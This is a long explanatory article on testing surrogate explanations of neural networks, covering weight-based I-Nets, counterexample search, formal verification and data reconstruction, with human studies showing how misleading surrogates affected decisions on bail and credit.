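The standard logistic curve would keep most thresholds close to 0.5, so Marton and colleagues use a steeper version, 1/(1 + e^−3x). At x = 1, the steeper curve gives 0.95 instead of 0.73.

Each split in a soft tree has a weight for every feature and a bias, and each leaf has two numbers, for a total of 184 numbers with the credit card data.

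Once trained, the I-Net needs only a network's weights to produce a surrogate. But the surrogate's thresholds are on a scale from 0 to 1, and converting them back into dollars or months requires each feature's smallest and largest values in the training data. An outsider would normally get these values along with the network, because it cannot process a client's details without them.

### Why weights might reveal where the data lay

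A network's weights depend on the inputs it was trained on. The hidden units in these networks output their weighted sum z if it is positive and zero otherwise. Under plain gradient descent, the basic training method, a training case changes a unit's weights only if z is positive, and it changes each weight in proportion to the value of the feature that weight multiplies. The unit's final weights are therefore their starting values plus a weighted sum of training inputs. If nearly every client's April payment is close to zero, the weights on that feature will hardly change. Marton and colleagues used Adam, a variant that rescales every step, so their networks' weights reflect the training inputs less directly.

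Queries can reveal some of these traces too, since the weights determine the network's answers. For example, a network's decision boundary may be more detailed where it had many cases to separate. An algorithm that fits a tree to the answers cannot interpret such details, but the I-Net can learn to because it trains on 9,000 networks whose training data are known.

The I-Net's advantage may therefore come from these examples rather than from the weights. One could test this by training a second I-Net on the same networks' outputs for a fixed set of inputs instead of on their weights. Marton and colleagues did not make this comparison.

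A network's weights can at best reveal the data used to train it. If a bank uses one network in two towns, the I-Net produces the same tree for both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that, for explanations in general, whether the right one can be singled out depends on the task and the system, not just the network.

I-Nets are also in tension with privacy, one of the main reasons for withholding training data, because the better an I-Net works, the more the weights must reveal about where the data lay.

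### Results on eight datasets

Marton and colleagues compared the I-Net's trees with trees fitted to three kinds of queries. The table shows fidelity on real test data, in percent. The last column gives the constant surrogate's score, which is not in the paper. For seven datasets, this score can be inferred from the preprint, where different surrogates have exactly the same score or scores that add up to 100%, as they did for credit card default. The figure for medical insurance is a rough estimate from the actual outcomes.

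| Dataset | I-Net | Random distributions | Uniform | Normal | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic survival | 95.5 | 71.1 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 60.7 |
| Medical insurance | 82.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.8 | about 53 |
| Breast cancer (original) | 97.1 | 83.6 | 39.4 | 31.9 | 68.1 |
| Breast cancer (diagnostic) | 80.4 | 56.4 | 37.9 | 33.4 | 71.4 |
| Heart disease | 73.3 | 74.7 | 85.7 | 80.3 | 60.0 |
| Cervical cancer | 84.7 | 65.4 | 71.9 | 60.8 | 84.7 |
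| House loans | 100.0 | 77.1 | 96.9 | 59.8 | 86.9 |
| Credit card default | 75.8 | 69.2 | 74.8 | 34.3 | 74.7 |
| **Mean** | **86.19** | **73.20** | **72.75** | **59.70** | **about 70** |

The I-Net did best on six datasets. On medical insurance and heart disease, all three kinds of queries gave better trees.

The constant surrogate averages about 70%, so trees fitted to queries were barely better than no explanation at all, and those fitted to normally distributed queries were worse. The I-Net's average is clearly higher. It beat the constant surrogate by roughly 30 points on the first three datasets and by 9 to 13 points on three others, but by only about one point on credit card default. On cervical cancer the two scores are identical, which suggests that the I-Net's tree gives every patient the same answer. The comparison may be unfair to the I-Net, because an outsider may not know which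 constant answer to choose, but for credit card default the answer is easy to guess, since most people pay their bills.

The results for queries varied a lot between the ten trials. With random distributions, the standard deviation was 24 points for house loans and 28 for cervical cancer, and with normal queries it reached 34. The I-Net's standard deviation was zero because it always produces the same tree from the same weights. Its 86.19% is still uncertain, since training the I-Net or the original networks again could have given different trees.

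Some of the test sets are also small. For heart disease, the tree agreed with the network on 22 of 30 patients, so the score has a standard error of about 8 points. The perfect score for house loans comes from 61 applicants, so the true disagreement rate could be almost 5%. Marton and colleagues do not report how well trees fitted to the real training data did on these eight datasets, so it is unclear how close the I-Net came to the best possible small tree.

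With soft trees that use all features, the I-Net averaged 92.10%, while uniform queries, the best of the three kinds of query, averaged 82.82%. Uniform queries scored higher on medical insurance (91.2% against 77.4%) and diagnostic breast cancer (97.5% against 94.6%), and both methods scored 100% on original breast cancer and house loans.

The I-Net's higher average comes entirely from two datasets, cervical cancer and credit card default, where uniform queries gave 43.3% and 38.8%. On the other six, uniform queries averaged 96.8% and the I-Net 94.6%. On cervical cancer, the I-Net's soft tree matched the network on only one more patient than the constant surrogate would have. On credit card default, it scored 83.3%, almost nine points above the constant surrogate. But every split in that tree combines all 23 features, and Marton and colleagues admit that such trees are much harder to understand.

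### Dependence on the training networks

An earlier version of the I-Net learned from networks that were created differently. The researchers drew random functions of the same kind as the surrogate, such as random trees, used them to label uniformly distributed inputs, and trained networks on the labeled data. With ordinary trees, this I-Net averaged only 50.66% on the eight datasets. On seven of them, it scored exactly what it would have by always giving the same answer, and on four of those seven, that would have been the less common answer. With soft trees, it averaged 86.40% and beat the newer version by 15 points on medical insurance.

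The new collection changed both the input distributions and how cases were labeled, so the comparison cannot show which change helped. Still, an I-Net can fail completely on networks unlike those it was trained on. An outsider who uses an I-Net instead of queries still relies on someone's guess about what real data look like.

Apart from the change of parameters partway through, the generator's features vary independently, whereas in real data a client's August and September bills tend to rise and fall together. The two-dimensional experiment, where the I-Net scored 99.8%, used data from the same generator as the I-Net's training data, so the score is weak evidence of how well the I-Net handles real data.

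The networks must also have the same shape, because the I-Net takes their weights as a list of fixed length. For a network with 128 hidden units and one output, the list has 3,201 numbers if there are 23 features, but 1,409 if there are nine. A different number of features or hidden units would require a new I-Net and thousands of new networks to train it. Marton and colleagues tested the I-Net only on two-class tasks, using networks with a single hidden layer that they had trained themselves with the same settings.

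Another difficulty is that shuffling the hidden units, along with their weights, changes the list but not the network's answers. With 128 units there are about 4 × 10²¹⁵ possible orders, and the I-Net has to learn that they all describe the same network. Bartelt and colleagues used a fixed random seed, partly to make their networks comparable. If this gave every network the same starting weights, it would have made the lists easier to read, but a bank's network will have started from different weights.

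Marton and colleagues plan to look for a better way to represent the weights. A design that ignored the order of the units would remove this difficulty, and training the I-Net on a more varied collection of networks could make it more widely applicable. Neither change would let an outsider measure the fidelity of a particular tree.

### The I-Net's credit card tree

The first split in the I-Net's tree for the credit card network tests whether the client's latest payment was at least three months late. If it was, the tree predicts "Default". Otherwise, it predicts "No Default". The remaining splits change only the probabilities in the leaves.

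Marton and colleagues call this split very reasonable because clients with such late payments default far more often than others. This is evidence that the rule is a sensible way to predict defaults, but not that the network uses it.

The paper similarly compares the leaves' probabilities with actual outcomes. On the "No Default" side, two leaves give probabilities of 81% and 76% for "No Default", and 79% of the clients there did avoid default. For clients who had also been more than four months late five months earlier, the tree gives 62% and the actual share was 54%. But the I-Net was trained to match networks' predictions, so its probabilities should be compared with how often the network predicts "No Default" in each leaf, which the paper does not report.

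The tree also contains a questionable rule. According to the preprint, among clients with very late payments, the probability of default is about 10 percentage points higher if a past payment exceeded 143,000 New Taiwan dollars. It is odd that paying more should make default more likely, and few clients ever pay that much. Marton and colleagues criticize the same kind of rule in the tree fitted to queries.

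The published figures also show how little of the network's behaviour the tree captures:

1. On the 3,000 test clients, the tree agreed with the network 2,274 times and the constant surrogate 2,242 times. The difference of 32 must come from clients for whom the tree predicts "Default".
2. There are few such clients. Overall, 77.9% of clients avoided default, compared with at most 79% on the "No Default" side of the tree and 29% on the other. Even allowing for rounding, at most about 3% of clients can be on the "Default" side, or just under 100 of the test clients if the split is typical.
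3. For the tree to gain 32 agreements from fewer than 100 clients, the network must have answered "Default" for between 32 and about 65 of them.

The network predicted "Default" for about 758 test clients, so the tree reproduces fewer than one in ten of these predictions. The tree may be right that very late payments lead the network to predict default, but it doesn't explain why the network predicts default for the other 700 or so.

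An outsider could not have discovered this from the tree alone. Comparing the tree with the network on invented queries would not reveal it reliably either, because the I-Net is supposed to ignore regions without data. Low agreement could mean that the tree is bad, or that it rightly left out regions with no clients.

### Exact trees

One can also convert the weights into a tree that matches the network on every input. Take a small network with two hidden units that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₂ − 0.5). Each unit is either active or zero, and once we know which, the output is a simple formula:

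| Is x₁ above x₂? | Is x₂ above 0.5? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5 |
| Yes | No | x₁ − x₂ |
| No | Yes | 0.5 − x₂ |
| No | No | 0 |

The two questions are the splits of a tree and the formulas are its leaves. This tree has 100% fidelity for any population, but its size can double with every hidden unit. The credit card network's 128 units allow about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations. Many cannot occur, and *Towards formal explainability*, a dissertation on such trees, describes how to remove those branches. Even so, 128 flat boundaries can divide a 23-dimensional space into as many as 2 × 10²⁵ regions.

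*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) makes the conversion practical by building only the branches that at least one training case follows. The paper estimates that its method, RENTT, could convert a network with 10,000 hidden units in 3 to 30 minutes but might need up to 630 gigabytes of memory. The splits still combine many features, so the researchers summarize the tree by calculating each feature's importance.

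RENTT needs the training data to decide which branches to build. An outsider could use invented inputs instead, but the choice of inputs would then determine which branches appear, as it does for an ordinary surrogate. The weights contain the network's complete rule, but they do not directly show which parts of it apply to real clients.

Marton has since worked on training decision trees directly rather than deriving them from networks. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026), a thesis that does not list I-Nets among its contributions, presents GradTree. This method adjusts all the splits of a tree together, whereas CART chooses them one at a time and cannot revise an early choice. A tree that makes the decisions itself needs no surrogate, and Rudin recommends using models of this kind for high-stakes decisions. But training one requires data, so GradTree does not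 help an outsider who wants to understand a network that a bank already uses.

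## Testing a surrogate on generated inputs

An outsider without real data can still test a surrogate on generated inputs. They can search for inputs on which the surrogate and the network disagree, try to rebuild something like the training data from the network, or fit several surrogates to different queries and compare them. None of these methods measures the surrogate's fidelity on real inputs, but a search can refute a rule, and a solver can sometimes prove one if the network is small.

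### Searching for counterexamples

Random queries soon find a counterexample if the surrogate is wrong in a large part of the input space. A targeted search helps find smaller regions of error. *Explaining Black-Box Models Using Interpretable Surrogates* (Kuttichira, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) fits a decision tree in rounds. Each round searches for the input where the tree differs most from the model, adds that input and the model's output to the data used to fit the tree, and fits the tree again.

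For the loan network, suppose the search covers incomes up to 100 (in thousands) and up to twelve late payments, and measures the disagreement between tree and network by how far z is on the wrong side of zero. The worst input for the original tree is an income of 51 with twelve late payments, where the tree predicts "repay" but z is −9.4. Refitting the tree with this extra query moves the first split from an income of 50 to 55.5 and leaves the other rules unchanged. The tree now agrees with the network on applicant E, who earns 52 and has three late payments, so fidelity on the ten applicants rises from 70% to 80%.

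The next two rounds find incomes of 56 and 59, again with twelve late payments. They move the split to 58 and then 59.5, which changes nothing for any of the ten applicants. Because the search picks inputs where the disagreement is largest, it can spend many rounds on kinds of applicants that almost never occur.

### Automata and perfect test scores

Some of the best evidence for counterexample search comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state after each. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used finite automata as surrogates for such networks. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. Each symbol moves it to a state, and the last state determines whether it accepts the sequence. The procedure is based on L\*, an algorithm from 1987:

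1. L\* has the network classify chosen sequences until it can build the smallest automaton that fits the answers.
2. The procedure compares this automaton with another simplified model, made by grouping similar internal states of the network.
3. If the two disagree about a sequence, the network classifies it. If the automaton was wrong, L\* uses the counterexample to improve it. Otherwise, the procedure makes the grouping finer.
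4. The procedure stops when the two models agree or time runs out.

Every counterexample is genuine, because the network itself has classified it.

Weiss and colleagues trained one network to recognize balanced parentheses mixed with letters. It classified all of its roughly 44,600 training sequences correctly. Most counterexamples added one more level of nesting to the surrogate automaton, but the second to last was an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted, which showed that the network had not quite learned the rule.

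For comparison, the researchers also looked for counterexamples by random sampling, which found only two in 400 seconds. The resulting automaton handled parentheses nested two deep and matched the network on 87.1% of the training sequences, compared with eight deep and 99.98% for the automaton from the directed search.

Another network learned to recognize simple email addresses and correctly classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test sequences. Within seconds, the directed search found that the network accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

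A counterexample shows only that the surrogate differs from the network. Weiss and colleagues could tell that the network was wrong because they knew the rule for what counts as an email address. No such rule determines who will default on a credit card, so an auditor could correct the surrogate but would not know whether the network's answer was a mistake.

The procedure can also stop too early, because the automaton and the grouped states can agree with each other when neither matches the network. In 54 experiments with randomly generated languages, it recovered the intended language exactly 36 times, but in one case it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. It ran out of time on the email network, where its last complete automaton had 134 states and was hardly better than chance on the training sequences.

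The procedure needs the network's internal states, so someone who can only query the network would need another method, such as random sampling. It also assumes a short list of symbols, so it suits letters better than monthly payment amounts. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method for very large or infinite sets of symbols.

### Proving that a leaf is right

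If a search finds no counterexample, there may still be one. Formal verification can settle the question for a single leaf of a tree. Each split on the way to the leaf limits one feature, so the leaf covers a box-shaped region R. If the leaf's answer is a, the solver has to decide whether

$$\exists\, x \in R:\; f(x) \neq a$$

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes two possible results. The solver either returns a counterexample, which is an input x in the region for which the leaf's rule fails, or proves that the rule holds for every input in the region. In practice it may also run out of time, which leaves the rule neither proved nor disproved.

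For the loan network this takes one calculation per leaf, because z is lowest or highest at a corner of the box:

| Leaf | Worst case in its region | z there | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above 50: repay | Just above 50, twelve late payments | about −9.5 | default |
| Income of 30 or less: default | 30, no late payments | 0.5 | repay |
| Income 30 to 50, fewer than two late payments: repay | Just above 30, one late payment | about −0.5 | default |
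| Income 30 to 50, two or more late payments: default | 50, two late payments | 0.5 | repay |

All four leaves are false somewhere, although the tree matched the network on all sixteen of its queries.

Hidden units make the calculation harder. Take an invented network with one input x between 0 and 1:

$$z = 0.1 + \max(0,\,x-0.2) - \max(0,\,x-0.4)$$

Suppose we want to prove that z is always positive. The first hidden unit is between 0 and 0.8 and the second between 0 and 0.6, so z must be between −0.5 and 0.9. These bounds allow negative values, so the solver splits the input range at 0.4, where the second unit switches on. Up to 0.4, the second unit is zero and z is between 0.1 and 0.3. Above 0.4, the two units rise together and z is exactly 0.3. z is positive in both parts, which completes the proof.

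This method of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. As with exact trees, the number of parts can double with every hidden unit. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, though verifiers have improved quickly in recent years.

### The query for the credit card rule

The credit card tree predicts "No Default" for any payment above 373,000. If the payment is the one from April, this threshold is about 0.706 on the scale from 0 to 1. To test the rule, a solver would look for a client x that satisfies all of the following:

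$$x \in [0,1]^{23}, \qquad x_{\text{April}} > 0.706, \qquad c + \sum_{i=1}^{128} v_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i) > 0$$

The sum runs over the network's hidden units, w and v are weights, b and c are constants, and a positive total means "Default". The outcome is unknown, but if the solver finds such a client, the rule is false. If it proves that none exists, the rule is true of the network, though it would still apply to only six of the 30,000 real clients.

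A solution might describe an absurd input, such as a client whose sex is halfway between the two codes in the data. The auditor can rule out such inputs by adding conditions, for example that coded features take only their permitted values, or that payments stay within published ranges. Each condition makes a counterexample more believable but reduces the range of inputs that a proof covers.

A solver can also look for wrong-feature errors by searching for two clients who differ only in repayment status and get different answers from the network. If it proves that no such pair exists, the network ignores repayment status everywhere, which testing 300 random pairs cannot establish. This query applies the network twice, once to each client. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the field's standard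 query format could not express properties that apply a network more than once until a new version was released in 2026.

### What current verifiers can handle

The competition gives a good idea of current limits. The size of the network matters, but so do the number of inputs and the size of the region. The credit card network was not in the competition and is in the table for comparison:

| What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Region to check |
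|---|---|---|---|
| Certifies that a controller is safe | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Every state within set limits |
| Predicts credit card default | 3,201 | 23 | Nearly the full range of most features |
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 30 | A box around variations of one sentence |
| Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | Part of the range of flight situations |
| Classifies photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to the pixels of one photograph |

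The largest network was the same one in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). A proof about that network covers only variations of one photograph, whereas a leaf of a surrogate tree usually covers a much larger part of the input space.

The sentence classifiers have a single hidden layer of 128 units, like the credit card network, and the tools had 20 seconds for each query about them. Those queries covered regions smaller than a typical leaf, but the competition also included artificial networks with up to 100 inputs, each of which could take any value from 0 to 1. The credit card query is therefore probably feasible, though the time it takes would depend on the weights.

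In the main part of the 2026 competition, the best tool solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It still fails on some harder problems. When one team used it to test whether six image classifiers resist small changes to their inputs, 2,994 of 60,000 checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds each.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The best tool had one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, but another highly ranked tool had 94. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the auditor has to trust a tool's report that none exists, because the competition does not yet require checkable proofs. Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a longer-term goal.

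One set of problems in the competition amounts to checking a surrogate. The network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the surrogate consists of linear models, each for a different region. For each region, the solver has to prove that

$$Ax + b + l \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; Ax + b + u$$

where Ax + b is the linear model and l and u are the permitted errors. A proof limits the surrogate's error for any population in that region. The network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs.

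*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) checked short programs meant to explain small parts of language models, using a solver to compare them with small networks fitted to the model's behaviour. Two programs matched all the examples used to build them. One was supposed to describe how a model chooses a closing quotation mark, but the solver found a sequence of three symbols for which the program chose a double quotation mark and the model a single one. The other described how a model handles brackets, and the solver proved it correct for every input in a limited set. That proof also depends on how well the small network imitates the model.

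Some researchers verify the surrogate instead of the network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits trees to networks that control cooperating agents, then checks properties of the trees. But it measures the trees' fidelity on 20,000 held-out examples, so a property proved for a tree may not hold for the network wherever the two differ. Ruling this out would require a separate query for every leaf, and each tree has about 1,801 leaves when its depth is 15.

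When exact verification takes too long, sampling within each leaf gives a weaker guarantee. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) does something similar for boxes in which a network should always give the same answer. If the network gives the leaf's answer at 300 random points in a leaf, an auditor can be 95% confident that it gives another answer in less than 1% of the leaf's volume. But that 1% may contain most of the real clients in the leaf.

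### Reconstructing data from the network

Someone without the training data might try to generate similar data to estimate a surrogate's fidelity on real inputs. Researchers developed methods for this mainly for data-free distillation, which trains a smaller network from a larger one. The generated data could in principle also be used to fit or test a surrogate.

Lopes, Fenu and Starner (2017), in *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Deep Neural Networks*, generated inputs that produced activations similar to those of the training data. Their method needs a summary of the original activations, so somebody has to record one while the data are available. Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks*, needed only the network. They used the last layer's weights to judge which classes the network treats as similar, chose plausible output probabilities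 on that basis, and adjusted random inputs until the network produced those probabilities.

Marton and colleagues describe both methods as using part of the training data or layer activations, which fits the earlier method better. They also object that such methods still depend on querying the network properly, and this applies to both because an unrealistic input can produce a realistic output. In the loan network, z is 1.0 for an applicant with an income of 45 and one late payment, for one with an income of 35 and none, and for one with an income of 135 and ten. The output doesn't show which of these applicants is typical.

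In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) generated inputs using the averages and variances of training activations, which many image networks store in their normalization layers. The credit card network has no such layers, since its 3,201 numbers are all ordinary weights and biases. In *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, Micaelli and Storkey (2019) trained a generator to produce inputs on which the large and small networks disagree. This is a form of counterexample search, and the inputs do not have to look real.

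Researchers can sometimes recover training examples from a network's weights. Haim, Vardi and colleagues did this in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) for small image classifiers trained on a few hundred images. In theory, after long training, the weights of such a network approach a combination of contributions from individual training examples. The researchers searched for a set of images that would account for the weights, and some of the results clearly matched training images.

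This would be much harder for the credit card network. Stored as 32-bit numbers, its weights and biases occupy about 13 kilobytes, or less than four bits for each of the 27,000 clients outside the test split. They might reveal a few clients or the rough outline of the data, but they cannot contain every client's record. The theory also implies that the recoverable examples are those closest to the decision boundary. These would be a poor sample for estimating fidelity, because most clients may be far from the boundary.

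As with the I-Net, better recovery means less privacy. If an outsider could reconstruct real clients' records from the weights, a bank that withheld those records for privacy would have to withhold the network too. Even a method that recovers only the distribution may expose unusual people if it recovers it in detail.

The owner could instead disclose a few training examples. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Shared Deep Learning Models via Explicable Boundary Trees*, selected 102 of 60,000 images of handwritten digits and arranged them in a tree. A new image gets the label of the closest image in the tree, and these labels had 99.72% fidelity to the network. However, the tree measures closeness by the network's outputs, not by the images themselves, so the network has to process each new image first. Its output already contains the label, which makes the high fidelity less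 impressive.

Wu and colleagues chose images near the decision boundary, so an auditor also can't use them to estimate how often a separate surrogate agrees with the network. With 102 images drawn at random, an auditor could have estimated this rate for any surrogate to within about 13 percentage points.

Most of the evidence on reconstruction concerns images and may not carry over to tables. Anyone can see whether a reconstructed image looks like a handwritten digit, but it's hard to judge whether a row of 23 numbers could describe a credit card client. Comparing the rows with published averages and quantiles might show that the reconstruction is bad, but it can't confirm that the reconstruction is accurate.

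### Comparing surrogates fitted to different queries

An outsider can also fit several surrogates, each to a different query distribution. If two surrogates give different answers for an input, at least one of them differs from the network there, and querying the network once on that input shows which.

Suppose an auditor fits a second tree to the loan network, using incomes of 10, 30, 50 and 70 with zero to three late payments. The algorithm used for the original tree now produces these rules:

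- Income of 40 or less: repay only with no late payments and an income above 20.
- Income above 40: repay with fewer than three late payments, or with an income above 60.

Both trees match the network on all of their own queries. Here are their answers for three other invented applicants:

| Income | Late payments | Original tree | Second tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0 | default | repay | repay |
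| 42 | 2 | default | repay | default |
| 65 | 6 | repay | repay | default |

The trees disagree about the applicants with incomes of 28 and 42, and each tree is wrong about one of them. Both make the same wrong prediction for the applicant with an income of 65, because neither set of queries included anyone with more than three late payments.

Small trees are easy to compare completely. The original tree has four leaves and the second has six, so their leaves overlap in at most 24 regions. The auditor can list the regions where the trees' predictions differ and query the network in each.

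If there are only two possible answers, then whenever two surrogates disagree, exactly one of them matches the network. So if they disagree on a share d of real inputs, their error rates add up to at least d, and at least one surrogate has an error rate of d/2 or more.

In the credit card case, the I-Net's tree predicts "No Default" for about 97% of clients or more, while the tree fitted to invented clients predicts "Default" for almost everyone. The trees disagree on at least 97% of clients, so one of them must be wrong about the network's prediction for at least 48%. An auditor could estimate this disagreement from published figures on repayment status and payments, without seeing any client's records. Querying the network on a few clients with typical values would then suggest which tree to distrust.

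Agreement between surrogates is much weaker evidence. In the credit card case, the ordinary tree and the soft tree with one feature per split each gave the wrong answer for 74.7% of the real test clients, so they must have agreed on a wrong answer for at least 49% of them. Both trees were built from queries with randomly chosen distributions, which can easily miss the same real clients.

Trying many query distributions makes it more likely that at least one surrogate will differ, and Marton and colleagues' ten trees did vary widely in fidelity. But surrogates can share errors even when their query distributions differ. A depth limit of three may force every tree to leave out the same small region. If the August and September bills are correlated in every set of queries, all the trees may split on the wrong one. Agreement between surrogates is therefore stronger evidence if the auditor also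 varies the depth limit, the fitting algorithm and the correlations between features.

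## Decisions made on the basis of a wrong explanation

People use surrogates to make decisions, such as whether a court should use a model or what a bank should tell a rejected applicant. In one experiment, most law students who read a misleading surrogate were willing to deploy a model that almost nobody accepted after seeing the model's actual rules. Surrogates have also exposed faults in models that the developers trusted. US and EU law requires lenders to explain refusals but does not specify how to test a surrogate.

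### The bail study

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether a surrogate could persuade people to accept a model they would otherwise reject. The model predicted which defendants would flee or commit a new crime if a judge released them on bail. The researchers built it from the records of about 32,000 defendants, and it predicted 83.3% of test cases correctly.

The researchers recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and first asked them which of 37 features a model should use. Race and gender were clearly the features the students most wanted to exclude. They most wanted to include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the features the students most wanted.

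They also built three surrogates of this model. They showed 41 of the students either one of the surrogates or the model itself, chosen at random, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
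| Second surrogate | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third surrogate | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

The second and third surrogates differ by only 0.7 points in fidelity, but by 78 points in the students' trust. A surrogate can leave out race and keep its fidelity because correlated features can replace it, so the fidelity scores gave the students no reason for suspicion. Their written comments suggest that they mainly looked for race and gender. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations, but most of those who saw the first or third surrogate trusted the model anyway.

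The groups were small, and the paper does not give their sizes. The percentages best fit 1 of 11 students, 7 of 10, 1 of 10 and 8 of 9, a total of 40, which is one fewer than took part. If these numbers are right, a difference as large as the one between the model and the third surrogate would arise by chance only about once in a thousand experiments. The difference between 70% and 88% amounts to one or two students, so it is unclear whether adding the features the students wanted made them more trusting.

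The other six students could explore several explanations, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races and getting a separate set of rules for each. Only one of the six would have deployed the model, but with so few people the true share could be anywhere from below 1% to 64%. These students had also taken part in the survey about which features to exclude, so they had a reason to ask about race. An auditor who does not suspect a feature may never ask about it.

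The model was a set of readable rules rather than a neural network, so the researchers could show it to a comparison group. The students who saw only a surrogate would probably have reacted the same way if it had imitated a network, since they could not see the model behind it. But the surrogates were rule sets too, which probably made 98% fidelity easier to reach. The researchers also chose which features to leave out, so the study doesn't show how often an honestly fitted surrogate would mislead people this badly.

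### Experiments with incorrect explanations

Other researchers have tested what people learn from incorrect explanations. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to sort pictures of buildings into three architectural styles. There were four groups of 40. One had no help, and the others received answers from a language model, with a correct explanation, an incorrect one or none. The answers were always right. The incorrect explanations justified them with features of a different style. Afterwards, everybody classified more buildings without help:

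| Help | Correct with help | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

While people had help, those with incorrect explanations did 6.5 points worse than those with correct ones, a statistically significant difference but less than one picture out of twelve. Once the help was removed, the gap was 9.2 points, which was not significant (p = 0.085). The evidence is therefore weak for the abstract's claim that incorrect explanations impaired "procedural knowledge", meaning the ability to do the task alone. The group with incorrect explanations also did almost as well without help as the group that had received no explanations.

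The evidence that the explanations affected what people believed about the styles is slightly better. When participants described each style in their own words, those who had read incorrect explanations averaged 54.6 out of 100, compared with 62.4 for those who had received only answers. Participants with incorrect explanations trusted the AI about as much as those with correct ones (47.1 and 48.8 out of 100), so they do not seem to have noticed that anything was wrong.

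The buildings experiment measured what people learned about architecture, not about the AI. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, looked at the second question. Their 200 participants had to predict how a simulated AI would classify a curve. The AI used a rule that the researchers had chosen: a peak in one short stretch of the curve meant Class A, and a valley meant Class B. Similar peaks and valleys occurred elsewhere by chance, so participants needed a heatmap to find the stretch that mattered. The researchers shifted the heatmap by different amounts for different groups. After 20 practice curves with feedback, the participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more:

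| Overlap of heatmap and correct stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who named the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the two lowest groups had learned almost nothing. Yet 40% of one and 37% of the other agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with a perfect heatmap. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive. Overlap measures whether the heatmap points to the right place, so these levels are not fidelity scores, which measure whether two models give the same answers.

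Even a perfect explanation may have left some people with false beliefs. In the group with full overlap, 23 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, but nine of them described the wrong rule and two described none. These eleven may have made something like a wrong-feature error themselves, or they may just have found the rule hard to put into words. A decision tree has an advantage over a heatmap here because people can read its rule directly instead of having to work it out, but if that rule is wrong, they will learn the wrong rule.

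People do not always go along with a bad explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants to judge, with advice from an AI, whether songs had been winners or losers in the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants got plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI worked. They were less likely to follow the AI than those who got no explanation, and participants generally preferred their own intuition. Most people have opinions about songs, but few have opinions about which part of an abstract curve matters. An auditor reading a tree about credit card clients is probably somewhere in between. The auditor needs no special training to find a rule about a payment of 373,000 New Taiwan dollars odd, but a rule about the August bill looks as reasonable as one about the September bill.

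### The COMPAS score

The dispute over COMPAS, a secret score for the risk of rearrest, shows how much the form of a surrogate can matter. In 2016, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who had a medium or high score rather than a low one. Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for sex, age, criminal history and whether the person was later arrested again.

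The regression sorted people into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. It therefore treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. If COMPAS gives the 26-year-old a higher score because of age, and if black defendants in the middle group are younger on average, the regression will attribute part of the effect of age to race.

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker tested Rudin's objection that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. They estimated how the score falls with age and found a curve, although COMPAS's maker had described the relationship as linear. After they subtracted this curve, the remaining scores did not necessarily depend on race, except through age and criminal history. They could not rule out such a dependence because they lacked many of the answers to the 137-item questionnaire that COMPAS uses.

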